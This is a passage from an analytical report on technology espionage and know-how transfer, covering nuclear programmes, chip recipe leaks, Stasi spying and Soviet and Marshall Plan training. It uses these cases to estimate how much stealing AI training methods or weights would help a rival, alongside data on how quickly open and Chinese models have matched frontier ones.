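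Pakistan put Khan in charge of a new enrichment laboratory the following year. By his own account, it first enriched a little uranium in April 1978, just over two years after he left the Netherlands. Estimates of when the laboratory could first make weapons-grade uranium range from the early to the mid-1980s. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998.

Khan later sold the same designs through a network of middlemen. Iran bought drawings and parts in 1987 and more in the mid-1990s. Libya began buying in 1997 and later ordered enough parts for 10,000 machines. The table compares the three programmes. Its dates for Iran and Libya come from the findings of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate.

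| | Pakistan | Iran | Libya |
|---|---|---|---|
| First designs or parts | 1975 | 1987 | 1997 |
| People with experience | Khan, plus scientists from the national nuclear programme | Local engineers, with occasional advice from the network | Very few |
| Source of parts | European companies, then its own workshops | The network, then its own factories | Almost entirely the network |
| First enriched uranium | 1978 | Small tests between 1999 and 2002; reactor fuel level in 2006 | None by the end of 2003 |
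| Time taken | About 2 years | 12 to 19 years | None after 6 years |

Pakistan had two advantages that Iran and Libya could not buy. Khan had worked in the industry for more than three years, so he could tell his staff which problems to expect and which suppliers to call. He also began when European companies could legally export many of the parts. By the time Iran and Libya started, governments were watching for such orders. Much of what Iran received was second-hand or badly made, and its engineers had only drawings and a few meetings with the sellers to help them find the faults.

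Iran eventually succeeded because it persisted. It built its own factories, trained its own specialists and later designed better centrifuges than the ones it had bought. The Stuxnet computer virus destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges around 2009, but by 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. This supports the claim by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that stolen methods can give a "generative advantage", but the advantage took decades to appear and depended on Iran's own research.

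Libya tried to buy a complete plant instead. Parts arrived, but the country had little industry to make or repair them and few engineers to assemble them. In late 2001 or early 2002, the network also gave Libya documents describing a nuclear weapon, but Libya later told the IAEA that it had nobody qualified to evaluate them. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis lists what a state needs besides the will to build a bomb. The list includes chemists, materials specialists, processing plants and institutions that can manage a large construction project, almost none of which a middleman can sell.

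The comparison is somewhat unfair to Libya, which gave up its programme in December 2003 after American and British officials intercepted a shipment of parts. Iran had not enriched any uranium six years after its first purchase either. Politics also delayed Iran, which suspended enrichment for part of the time between 2003 and 2006. But Libya had made less progress than Iran towards building its own industry, so it might have failed even with more time.

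### How much of the skill can thieves write down?

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi offer a general explanation for such differences in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They contrast tacit knowledge with explicit knowledge, which they define as "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols" (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*). A spy can copy explicit knowledge, but to acquire tacit knowledge, people usually have to work beside someone who has it or repeat the trial and error.

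The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers, who said that newcomers needed years of practice before they could judge whether a design would work. The physicists who started the Manhattan Project had expected design to be easy. MacKenzie and Spinardi recall in The Independent that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too simple. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if designers stopped work for a generation, the skill could disappear and their successors would have to reinvent much of it.

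A later episode gave their prediction some support. In the 2000s the United States needed more of a warhead material code-named Fogbank, which it had last made in the 1980s. The plant had closed, most of the staff had left and the records were poor. Making the material properly again took years and tens of millions of dollars, partly because the original workers had never known one of the reasons their process worked. A thief who had stolen every document from the old plant would have been missing the same fact. But better records would have prevented some of the trouble, so part of what was lost was knowledge that could have been written down.

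The main counterexample is an American experiment from the 1960s. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, hired three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and gave them only unclassified information. By 1967 they had produced a design that the laboratory's experts judged credible. This suggests that able newcomers can use ordinary physics to make up for much of the experience they lack. However, the three physicists never had to build anything, and when they described a test they wanted to run, the laboratory's specialists told them what the result would be.

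R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer, made a similar objection about centrifuges in the journal *International Security* in 2014. He argued that many developing countries could build simple centrifuges without foreign help, because small teams in several countries had already done so. If he is right, a shortage of competent engineers and managers held Libya back more than a shortage of secrets did.

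Britain's first bomb complicates both positions. William Penney, one of the British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, led its design. The project still took from January 1947 to October 1952, nearly two years longer than the Soviet project, which relied mostly on papers. This suggests that resources can matter more than either papers or experienced people, and because Britain spent far less than the Soviet Union did, the comparison doesn't show that papers are better than people.

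A spy cannot easily copy research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth trying. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that the more this ability separates the leading AI developers from the rest, the less spying will help the others. The people themselves can move, but the Soviet Union distrusted returned spies such as George Koval and made limited use of them, whereas Pakistan trusted Khan enough to put him in charge. A company that openly hires a competitor's researcher does not face this distrust, which may be one reason hiring is so important in the chip cases.

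### The Samsung recipe and CXMT

The closest parallel to a training recipe is a chipmaker's process recipe plan, which lists every step in making a chip, with the equipment and settings for each. South Korean prosecutors say that ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese company founded in 2016, obtained Samsung's plan for an 18-nanometre memory chip. Samsung had spent five years and 1.6 trillion won (about $1.1 billion) on the technology, according to *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China* (Diep, 2025).

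CXMT allegedly had a written plan to acquire Samsung's DRAM technology. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM* relays a Korean report on leaked court documents about "Project Hefei", a development plan from around August 2016. Under this plan, CXMT would have Samsung's recipe by September, hire key engineers by October, finish research in July 2017 and produce 10,000 wafers, the discs that chips are cut from, each month by August 2018.

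Former Samsung employees first tried to write a recipe from memory, with poor results. They were then joined by a process engineer named Park, who had filled 12 notebook pages by hand with details of the process in September 2016, according to investigators' findings reported by 채 (2026), in *"100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다*. Diep writes that the engineer copied about 600 steps this way because Samsung might have detected copied files or photographs. Prosecutors told the appeal court that CXMT's own recipe had 536 steps at first and 615 after the company hired a specialist in one kind of equipment, as reported by 이 (2026), in *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고*.

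Twelve pages can therefore contain much of a billion-dollar process, at least for readers who already know the field. CXMT recruited such readers by offering Korean engineers at least twice their previous salary after tax. Prosecutors say that some members of its second development team received between 1.5 and 3 billion won over four to six years. The upper figure is about $2 million, so even 100 engineers paid that much would have cost only about a fifth of what Samsung spent on development.

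Even with the recipe and the engineers, CXMT took much longer than planned to start production. Prosecutors say mass production of the 18-nanometre chips began in 2023, five years after the target in Project Hefei. CXMT had announced in 2019 that it was making memory chips with a slightly older process, so the delay is shorter if those chips count. The company had to adapt the recipe to its own factory, and Asia Business Daily's *Prosecutors Indict Former Samsung Executive and Others for Leaking ‘K-Semiconductor’ Technology* reports that it allegedly also obtained technology from SK Hynix, another Korean chipmaker. Diep dates that second leak to June 2020.

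### What the Korean courts have decided

The courts have so far convicted two former Samsung managers over the leak. In April 2026 the Seoul High Court sentenced one, Kim, to six years and four months in prison and a fine of 200 million won, according to Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductor Technology Leak to China*. The sentence followed a retrial and was four months longer than the previous one. The other, Jeon, received seven years in the same month. On 22 October the High Court reduced that to five because he had not worked directly on development and was testifying in related cases. Prosecutors indicted ten people in December 2025. Most of the defendants still deny knowing that the recipe was stolen and say they combined their own experience and memories.

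Jeon contradicted them in the appeal court, saying he was "100%" sure the recipe was Samsung's because CXMT ordered 1.5 trillion won of equipment all at once in 2018. He said a company would not take that risk unless it already knew the process worked. He had argued at his first trial that engineers could reproduce the recipe from memory, but on appeal he said he thought this was impossible.

This testimony is useful but not decisive. Jeon's cooperation helped shorten his sentence. He handled investment budgets, not process design, and told the court that he knew nothing about the 18-nanometre process itself. The equipment order is better evidence because it does not depend on his memory. Diep also reports that CXMT's materials matched Samsung's by 98.2%. That figure suggests copying, but it doesn't measure how many years the copying saved.

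Prosecutors estimate that the leak cost Samsung 5 trillion won in sales in 2024 alone and will cost the South Korean economy tens of trillions. They based the first figure on changes in market share, which probably overstates the effect of the theft. CXMT also had state money, experienced engineers and a large domestic market, and might have won some of those sales without the recipe. Estimates of CXMT's market share also differ, with Tom's Hardware putting it at 10% and 유 (2026), in *‘수십조원 피해’ 메모리 기술 유출, 고작 징역 6년4개월… 국민 90% “처벌 강화해야”*, at about 5%.

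The CXMT case is much stronger evidence than the Ding case that stolen methods can help create a serious competitor. Nobody is known to have built anything in the Ding case. CXMT had what Ding's startup lacked, including factories and several years to make mistakes.

### A lithography machine built with hired know-how

The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use very short-wavelength light to print circuits on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year, relying mainly on two anonymous people with knowledge of the project.

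The team included former ASML engineers, many of them recently retired. Reuters' sources said that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without them. Recruits worked under false names, and China's wider campaign to attract chip experts offered signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). About 100 recent graduates also took apart and reassembled lithography components while a camera filmed each desk. Others could study the films to learn some of what the graduates had learned.

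Hiring a competitor's former employees is not necessarily theft, and Reuters could not determine whether ASML had taken legal action against anyone in the project. In 2019, ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets. But the engineer filed for bankruptcy and, according to court documents, still works in Beijing with government support.

The prototype generates EUV light but had not produced a working chip by late 2025. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reported that it still had not produced any by August 2026. The main difficulty is the optics. ASML buys its mirrors from the German company Zeiss, and each takes months to make, so someone who knows exactly how the mirrors fit into the machine may still be unable to make them. A separate Chinese company has shown a 15-watt EUV light source, while ASML's commercial machines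 use 250 watts or more. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) estimates that the Chinese device is three to five years from mass production.

Forecasts of when China will catch up vary widely. The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Low, Turner and Dean (2026) argue in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* that forecasts of commercial-scale machines should start from the late 2030s. They note that ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers and that each machine has more than 100,000 components. The dates differ partly because they refer to different milestones, and making a few working chips with a prototype is much easier than building a machine that runs reliably in a factory.

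ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. If the late-2030s estimate is right, the former employees will have saved China some years but not most of the work. Hired researchers could probably save an AI developer a larger share of the work, because a developer can buy or rent most of its equipment and does not need to make anything as difficult as a Zeiss mirror. Under export controls, though, a Chinese developer may depend on this same machine for its advanced chips.

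### How the thefts came to light

In most of these cases, the owner did not notice the copying when it happened. In 1949, four years after Fuchs handed over the bomb design, British and American intelligence identified him by decrypting Soviet cables. The public did not learn about Hall until the mid-1990s, and he never faced charges. The United States detected the Soviet test within days from radioactive traces in the air, but those traces did not show that the bomb was a copy.

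Khan's colleague Frits Veerman became suspicious and warned his superiors, and the firm moved Khan to less sensitive work in 1975. Former Dutch prime minister Ruud Lubbers said in 2005 that the authorities had considered arresting Khan in 1975, but the CIA had asked them to let him continue so it could watch him. If he was right, the authorities noticed the theft and the technology still spread to three countries. Western governments recognised the scale of Pakistan's project only in the late 1970s, largely because of the parts it was ordering in Europe.

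Nobody caught Park copying the recipe by hand. According to 채, investigators began to uncover the leak in 2022, when they searched a server in another case and found a presentation containing photographs of Samsung's recipe. By then six years had passed, and CXMT was about to start mass production. A recipient of the recipe had taken the photographs, and Park reportedly complained afterwards that he had told the head of development not to take pictures.

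Recipients of physical technology also have to buy ore, machine parts or factory equipment, often from foreign companies that can report the order. An AI developer that steals a training technique can test it on chips it already owns. Because the developer might not need to buy anything that others would notice, the theft could take longer to discover than the four to six years in these cases.

### Where the comparison breaks down

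Software is much easier to copy than physical technology. Someone who steals a code repository can run it the same day on suitable chips. An engineer with a centrifuge drawing still has to make thousands of precise parts, and CXMT had to adjust hundreds of steps to its own machines. A developer can also check a stolen training technique with a small run before using a large cluster, whereas the Soviet programme had to build reactors before it could test its design. Small runs can give misleading results, as they did for the K2 team's data mixes, but a mistake sets a developer back days or weeks instead of years. The long delays in Iran and at CXMT therefore probably overstate how long a capable AI developer would need.

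AI research moves so quickly that stolen training methods lose value much faster than stolen centrifuge or chip designs. Khan could still sell 1970s designs in the late 1990s because old centrifuges enriched uranium as well as ever. CXMT could profit in 2023 from a process Samsung had developed in 2016, even though Samsung had since moved on to a 12-nanometre-class process. If AI training becomes three times as efficient each year, as Aschenbrenner estimates, a two-year-old recipe needs nine times as much compute as a current one, and a seven-year-old recipe needs about 2,200 times as much. A thief who took as long as CXMT would therefore have nothing worth using.

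Saving time may also matter more in AI than it did in the Cold War. The two or three years the Soviet Union saved were a modest part of that conflict, although they gave it a tested bomb before the Korean War began in 1950. Leading AI developers are often only months apart, so a theft that saved much less time could change which one is ahead.

There is no public record of anyone stealing a complete nuclear weapon, so these cases offer no direct parallel to the theft of weights. A stolen bomb would resemble stolen weights in that the thief would have the capability at once, without a research programme. But the owner would eventually find that a bomb was missing, while a developer still has its weights after someone copies them. The thief could also use the bomb only once, whereas a model can answer millions of requests, and anyone who has the file can share it without losing it. Engineers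 can learn a good deal about how to build a bomb by taking one apart, but much less about how to train a model by examining its weights.

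## Statistical studies of industrial espionage and know-how transfer

The history of a single theft can't show how far the thief would have got without it. Economists have tried to estimate this by comparing many industries or factories that received different amounts of foreign technology. Their best data on spying come from East Germany. Legal transfers of machinery and training to China and Italy provide better evidence on the difference between owning a finished product and knowing how to make or use it.

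### Two decades of East German spying

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, kept a database of the technical information that its informants sent from the West. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses this database to estimate how much the spying raised East German productivity. A discussion paper of the same title (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) explains an earlier version of the analysis in detail.

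The Stasi database lists 189,725 items that 2,968 informants sent between 1968 and 1989. Half of the informants sent four items or fewer, while one at the East German embassy in Washington sent 5,344. Stasi staff tagged each item with keywords such as "microelectronics" or "IBM", and Glitz and Meyersson used these keywords to sort the items into 16 industries. About two thirds of the items they could classify concerned computers, electronics and office equipment.

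Glitz and Meyersson then estimated each industry's total factor productivity, the part of its output that the amount of labour and equipment does not explain. If spying worked, an East German industry should have caught up faster after informants sent more information about it. They therefore compared the items of information received per unit of the industry's output over three years with the change in the productivity gap over the next three. In the discussion paper, an increase of one standard deviation, or 1.4 items per million euros of output, narrowed the gap by about 7%.

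This comparison could mislead if the Stasi sent more spies into industries that were about to catch up or fall behind anyway. To reduce this problem, Glitz and Meyersson compared each industry with its own average and adjusted for its patents and starting gap. They also looked for changes in the flow of information that the Stasi had probably not planned. Some came from informants already active in 1970, most of whom were specialists with long careers at one company, so the Stasi could not easily move them when its priorities changed. Others came from productive informants who stopped reporting, often perhaps because they retired or lost their jobs. Both approaches gave larger estimates than the main comparison, but the differences were not statistically significant.

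As a further check, they tested whether the Stasi's information appeared to help 18 other developed countries catch up with West Germany. East Germany did not share the information with those countries, so it should have had no effect, and the combined estimate was close to zero.

The study covers only 16 industries, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. When Glitz and Meyersson used one-year changes instead of three-year ones, their preferred estimate was smaller and was not statistically significant under their stricter test (p ≈ 0.3). A year may be too short to put a stolen design into production. Few intelligence services have opened comparable records, so it would be hard to repeat the study elsewhere.

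### How much the spying gained

Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without the spying, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The discussion paper had estimated a reduction of about 6%. By its figures, East German productivity was about 35% of the West German level in 1989, so a 13.3% reduction would have left it at about 30%.

That is a modest gain for 20 years of large-scale theft, but the theft was cheap. In the discussion paper, the benefit in 1988 alone was about 4.6 billion euros. The foreign intelligence service's operational budget was about 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks a year.

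Computers and electronics are the closest of the 16 industries to AI, because the technology moved fast and the Stasi concentrated on it. Despite the spying, East German productivity in this industry fell from about 21% of the West German level in 1972 to 19% in 1989. Without it, the 1989 figure would have been about 15%, according to the discussion paper. Stolen information could take a long time to arrive. In November 1986, Wolfgang Biermann of the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. Informants delivered parts of the technology between May and September 1988.

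A few items accounted for most of the benefit. The Stasi began grading information in 1980, and the 2.8% of graded items that received its top grade, "very valuable", had by far the largest measured effect. Low-value items also seemed to help a little, while those with the second-best grade did not. The results still fit Amodei's remark about valuable secrets that take up a few lines of code, and they suggest that the number of stolen files is a poor measure of the damage.

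The spying also helped most where East Germany's productivity was already close to the West's. Each item of information had about 12 times as much effect in the quarter of cases with the smallest productivity gap as in the quarter with the largest, where the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Glitz and Meyersson think engineers in the more advanced industries were better able to use what they received. This supports the view that a rival AI developer with a strong research team would gain more from stolen methods than a rival with a weak team.

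### Dependence on further copying

East German industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. Glitz and Meyersson estimate in their discussion paper that an extra 1.4 items per million euros of output reduced patent applications over the next three years by an amount equal to about half the East German average. They conclude that the spying displaced some of East Germany's own research.

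Patents are an imperfect measure of research. A company that copies a foreign chip may have nothing new to patent, even if its engineers work just as hard. *Innovation Under Central Planning* (Frieling, 2021) also found no statistically significant link between patenting and later productivity growth across 16 East German sectors between 1950 and 1989. The fall in patents may therefore overstate how much useful research East Germany lost.

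The historian Kristie Macrakis argued that the programme failed because the secrecy of spying clashed with the openness that science needs and because East Germany invested too much in theft. Glitz and Meyersson agree that East Germany's own research suffered but consider the spying a success overall. In their simulation of an East Germany without spies, additional research offsets only about a quarter of the lost productivity.

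Relying on theft may have hurt East German companies only after the theft stopped. After reunification in 1990, they lost access to Western secrets and had to compete with firms that had decades of experience in productive research. Glitz and Meyersson suggest that this dependence might have contributed to the region's poor economic performance, but they do not test the idea. An AI developer that relied on a spy at a competitor would run a similar risk if the competitor tightened its security.

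West Germany would have struggled to detect the spying from its economic effects. Glitz and Meyersson found no measurable change in West German productivity, partly because East and West German companies rarely competed for the same customers. Few of the informants in industry were exposed, according to the discussion paper. AI developers compete for customers, so a theft might reduce the victim's sales, but the victim could not infer from falling sales that someone had stolen its methods.

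### Soviet machinery with and without teachers

In the 1950s the Soviet Union helped China build 139 industrial complexes, known as the 156 Projects after the number first planned. *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) studies the 304 steel plants in these complexes, using annual plant reports from 1949 to 2000. Each plant was supposed to duplicate a particular Soviet one, receive Soviet machinery and blueprints, and have Soviet experts train its engineers, supervisors and technicians for about three years.

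Almost everything arrived late, because fires and railway accidents destroyed equipment and the experts' translators took longer than expected to learn Chinese. In July 1960, during a political quarrel, the Soviet Union suddenly withdrew its experts and stopped deliveries. By then 98 plants had received both machinery and training, 91 had received only machinery, and 115 had received neither. The last group kept using the older Chinese equipment that all the plants had started with.

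Giorcelli and Li treat these delays as a natural experiment, in which accidents determined the groups roughly at random. The three groups had similar staff, output and productivity before the transfers, and their performance had followed similar trends for five years.

Three plants meant to duplicate the same Soviet blast-furnace works illustrate the method. A fire destroyed the furnace intended for the plant in Taiyuan. The plants in Baotou and Tangshan received theirs, but the Soviet experts had time to train only the workers in Baotou. Gardner Clark, who studied the Soviet and Chinese steel industries, visited in the early 1960s and found systematic quality control and good steel in Baotou. In Tangshan, he wrote, workers were copying Soviet designs "without thinking" and scrapping an enormous amount of steel.

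### American machines and management training in Italy

The Marshall Plan, America's aid programme for post-war Europe, offered smaller Italian manufacturers a similar choice. They could apply to send managers to learn at American firms, to buy advanced American machines with subsidised loans, or to do both. In 1952, after firms in five regions had applied, the United States unexpectedly cut the budget, so only firms in one province of each region took part.

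Giorcelli (2019), in *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers*, compared firms that received the transfers they had applied for with firms that had applied for the same transfers but were in provinces the programme did not cover. Because both groups had applied, this avoids the common bias of comparing firms that sought help with firms that did not. The data cover all 6,065 eligible firms from five years before the programme to 15 years after it, according to Giorcelli's own summary in Microeconomic Insights, *How management practices drive firms’ performance in the long run*.

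The table gives the main results of both studies. The Italian figures for machines come from Giorcelli's 2016 draft, whose estimates differ slightly from the published ones.

| | Chinese steel plants | Italian firms |
|---|---|---|
| Machines alone | Output 12.0% higher after seven years, with no reliable gain after 20 | Productivity 8.7% higher after five years and 19.8% after ten, then no further rise |
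| Training | Output 7.9% higher than with machines alone after two years, 19.1% after 20 and 48.7% after 40 | Productivity 15% higher after one year and 49.3% after 15 |

If output changed steadily between the reported dates, the Chinese figures imply that machinery gave a plant roughly one extra year's worth of output over its first 20 years, and that training added about two and a half years' worth. No Chinese plant received training without machinery, so these figures do not show how much training alone would have added. In Italy, training worked without new machines, and firms that received both gained more than the sum of the separate effects.

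### Why the effects of training lasted longer

The Soviet machinery was among the best in the world when it arrived but was obsolete by the late 1960s. Trained plants were more likely to replace it with newer furnaces and to use a new steelmaking process that they had developed in China. The experts had encouraged them to set up their own research laboratories. After China opened to trade in 1978, the trained plants bought 17.2% less foreign replacement machinery than plants that had received only machinery, and exported 33.9% more steel to the West.

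Some of the training was much simpler. Soviet experts showed the plants how to test the chemistry of molten iron in two minutes instead of 50, so workers could correct a batch before it was finished. In Italy, managers learned to maintain machines regularly and keep track of orders. More than 90% of the firms adopted the new practices within three years and were still using them 15 years later. Their chance of surviving those 15 years was 90%, compared with 68% for firms that did not get the training.

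The Italian machines helped mainly firms that were already productive, much as Stasi information helped mainly the more advanced industries. An organisation that acquires something better may therefore not be able to use it well.

Both studies have limits. Chinese plant managers had reasons to exaggerate their output, although Giorcelli and Li point out that other industry experts checked the reports and that customers could confirm deliveries. The Italian study measures productivity from revenue, so a firm that raised its prices could look more efficient. Adjusting for this in the 2016 draft reduced the estimates but did not change the pattern. The Chinese results support the Italian ones in a very different economy, but the two studies are not fully independent because Giorcelli worked on both.

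A 2022 study by Stephan Heblich and colleagues seems to conflict with the Chinese results. It found that counties with one of the 156 Projects were ahead of similar counties in the 1980s but had lost their lead by 2010, because they had specialised too much and innovated less. Giorcelli and Li reply that trained plants could stay ahead of untrained ones even while the regions around them declined. That is plausible, but it means know-how can keep a factory competitive without making the surrounding economy richer.

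### Comparing machines with weights and teachers with stolen files

Machines resemble weights in that both are finished products of someone else's work. In both studies, the benefit of machines stopped growing or faded, while the benefit of training kept growing. This supports the argument that weights give a temporary advantage and methods a lasting one.

However, the comparison understates the value of weights in two ways. Chinese plants saw no measurable gain from their new machinery for the first two years, probably because workers struggled to operate it, whereas a thief with suitable chips could run stolen weights almost at once. Each furnace also served only one plant, so neither study can measure how widely a capability would spread if it were contained in a file that anyone holding it could copy freely.

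The main difference from theft of training methods is that China and Italy received help from people who wanted them to succeed, while a thief usually has files and nobody to explain them. The Chinese plants that received machinery and Soviet blueprints but no training gained no lasting advantage. The large gains from training people therefore better indicate what a developer would get from hiring a competitor's researchers than from stealing their code.

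In 1957, fewer than 35% of the technical staff in Chinese factories had studied beyond technical middle school. A rival AI developer would be better prepared than most of those factories, because it already employs people who have trained large models.

Of the three cases, East Germany's is the closest to a theft in which nobody trains the thief, since its engineers had to make sense of whatever the informants sent. Its gains were real but much smaller than those from training in China or Italy, and its own research may have suffered. It therefore gives less reason than the other two cases to expect that stolen methods would permanently improve a thief's research. But the Stasi also obtained chips and computers, and Glitz and Meyersson do not separate these from documents, so their study cannot directly compare stolen products with stolen methods.

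The two studies of training differ on how far know-how spreads beyond the first recipient. In China, suppliers and customers of trained plants produced about 20% more than those of plants that received only machinery, perhaps because the trained plants also taught engineers from related plants. In Italy, firms outside the programme learned very little from those inside it, and 88% of the managers who had visited America still worked for the same firm 15 years later. AI researchers change employers far more often than those managers did, so a stolen method could spread to other developers as people move, even if the thief tries to keep it secret.

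## How quickly rivals have matched AI models

The time a stolen method saves depends on how soon the thief would have found it, or an equally good one, without stealing. Past cases of rivals reproducing a new result give some idea of how long that takes. The best-studied early case is GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter language model that OpenAI described in May 2020.

### Who reproduced GPT-3

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study by Ben Cottier for Rethink Priorities, traced which organisations built models similar to GPT-3 and what slowed them down. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months of GPT-3's publication, but did not announce it for another year. Meta took 23 months to produce OPT-175B, the first successful deliberate copy. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, also tried to copy GPT-3 but had not succeeded by the time of the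 study.

Cottier concluded that compute was the main obstacle to matching GPT-3 for most organisations, followed by a shortage of people who could train such large models. Secrecy was less of an obstacle because OpenAI had published a paper about GPT-3. He put OpenAI's total compute cost, including failed attempts, at $49 million, with a 90% confidence interval of $15 million to $130 million. Meta's was about $6 million, partly because it had better chips and could use software and research that others had published in the meantime. In an average project of this kind, compute cost roughly 16 times as much as salaries.

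Skill could partly make up for money. Cottier estimated that a developer with about $10 million to spend on compute needed only four people with two years of combined experience in training large language models. A developer with $2 million would have needed talent and hardware that only the top three to seven labs had.

Google and DeepMind already had the chips and engineers but, according to Cottier, didn't know that a model like GPT-3 would be so useful or that making it bigger would bring predictable gains. Nobody needs to steal that kind of knowledge, because the developer reveals it by showing what the model can do. Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the biggest help to the organisations that followed, ahead of donated compute and free software.

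He also estimated that if OpenAI had published nothing, the ideas would have stayed exclusive for six months before someone else either built a model as capable as GPT-3 or discovered the scaling laws behind it, which predict how performance improves with size. This is close to the number that matters for theft, but it is a guess, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months.

### Reasoning models

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The company said that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning and that results improved when the model trained or "thought" for longer. It kept the recipe secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, on 20 January 2025, which is a lag of 130 days by the count of Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

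DeepSeek had a head start on some of the work. It had published GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm it used for R1, in February 2024, seven months before o1. News reports had also been describing OpenAI's reasoning research, code-named Q*, since November 2023. DeepSeek took about 14 months counting from those reports, rather than four counting from o1.

The release of o1 still showed every competitor that the approach worked. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls this a "four minute mile" effect, in which people put much more effort into something once they know it can be done. Several other labs released reasoning models within months of o1, sometimes using several times less training compute. Epoch AI's other example is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months of its release, using limited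 public information.

The teams that tried to reproduce R1 knew much more about it than DeepSeek had known about o1. DeepSeek released the weights and a paper describing the algorithm and reward rules, but not the training code or data. Within days, researchers in Berkeley had reproduced the basic effect in a small model that solved number puzzles, for less than $30.

Matching DeepSeek's results on harder problems took longer. Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied the published algorithm to a 32-billion-parameter model and scored 30 on problems from an American mathematics competition, compared with the 47 DeepSeek had reported for a model of the same size. They found four improvements to the training method that raised their score to 50, and published them in March 2025, about eight weeks after R1's release. Stealing the missing details would therefore have saved a strong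 team two months at most. That may not be typical, because a computer can check answers to mathematics problems, so the team could tell immediately whether a change had helped.

### How far behind open and Chinese models are in 2026

Most recent estimates compare open-weight models with the best closed ones. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so these estimates also show roughly how far China lags.

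Raschka measures how far an open model lags by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a combined index of benchmarks. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. On 3 December it was still the best open model but was 93 days behind. A lag measured on release day therefore understates how far behind open developers are on an average day. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

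Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging over every day from January to late May 2026. However, its estimate of a four-month lag depends on a lenient rule, under which an open model has caught up unless the closed one is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model's estimated score must instead be higher, the lag is six months. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

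The choice of tests can matter even more. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, it was only about two months behind. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and included two that are not public, so its figure is probably the more reliable guide to general ability. CAISI later found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was about as capable overall as a model OpenAI had released in December.

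*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), looked only at hacking skills. It estimated that leading open-weight models lag the frontier by four months on short tasks and by up to seven on simulated attacks against whole networks. AISI considers the second figure weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short tasks.

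| What was compared | Time of estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best open model, general ability (Raschka) | December 2026 | 3 months |
| Best open models, general ability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability (CAISI) | April 2026 | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, general ability (CAISI) | June 2026 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking (UK AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
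| GLM-5.3, hacking (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

A rival can catch up in one skill while remaining far behind in another. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, the model beat leading Anthropic and OpenAI models in a comparison of front-end coding, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had "reset the AI race overnight". But a week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5.

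### Is the lag growing or shrinking?

The estimates show different trends. Epoch AI's average lag was three months for 2023 to October 2025 and four months in early 2026. UK AISI's estimate for hacking fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026, but UK AISI warned that open models might not match the large jump that closed models had made in April. By Raschka's count, the lag at release was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. *How far behind are open models?*, by contrast, found the gap was smallest around the release of R1.

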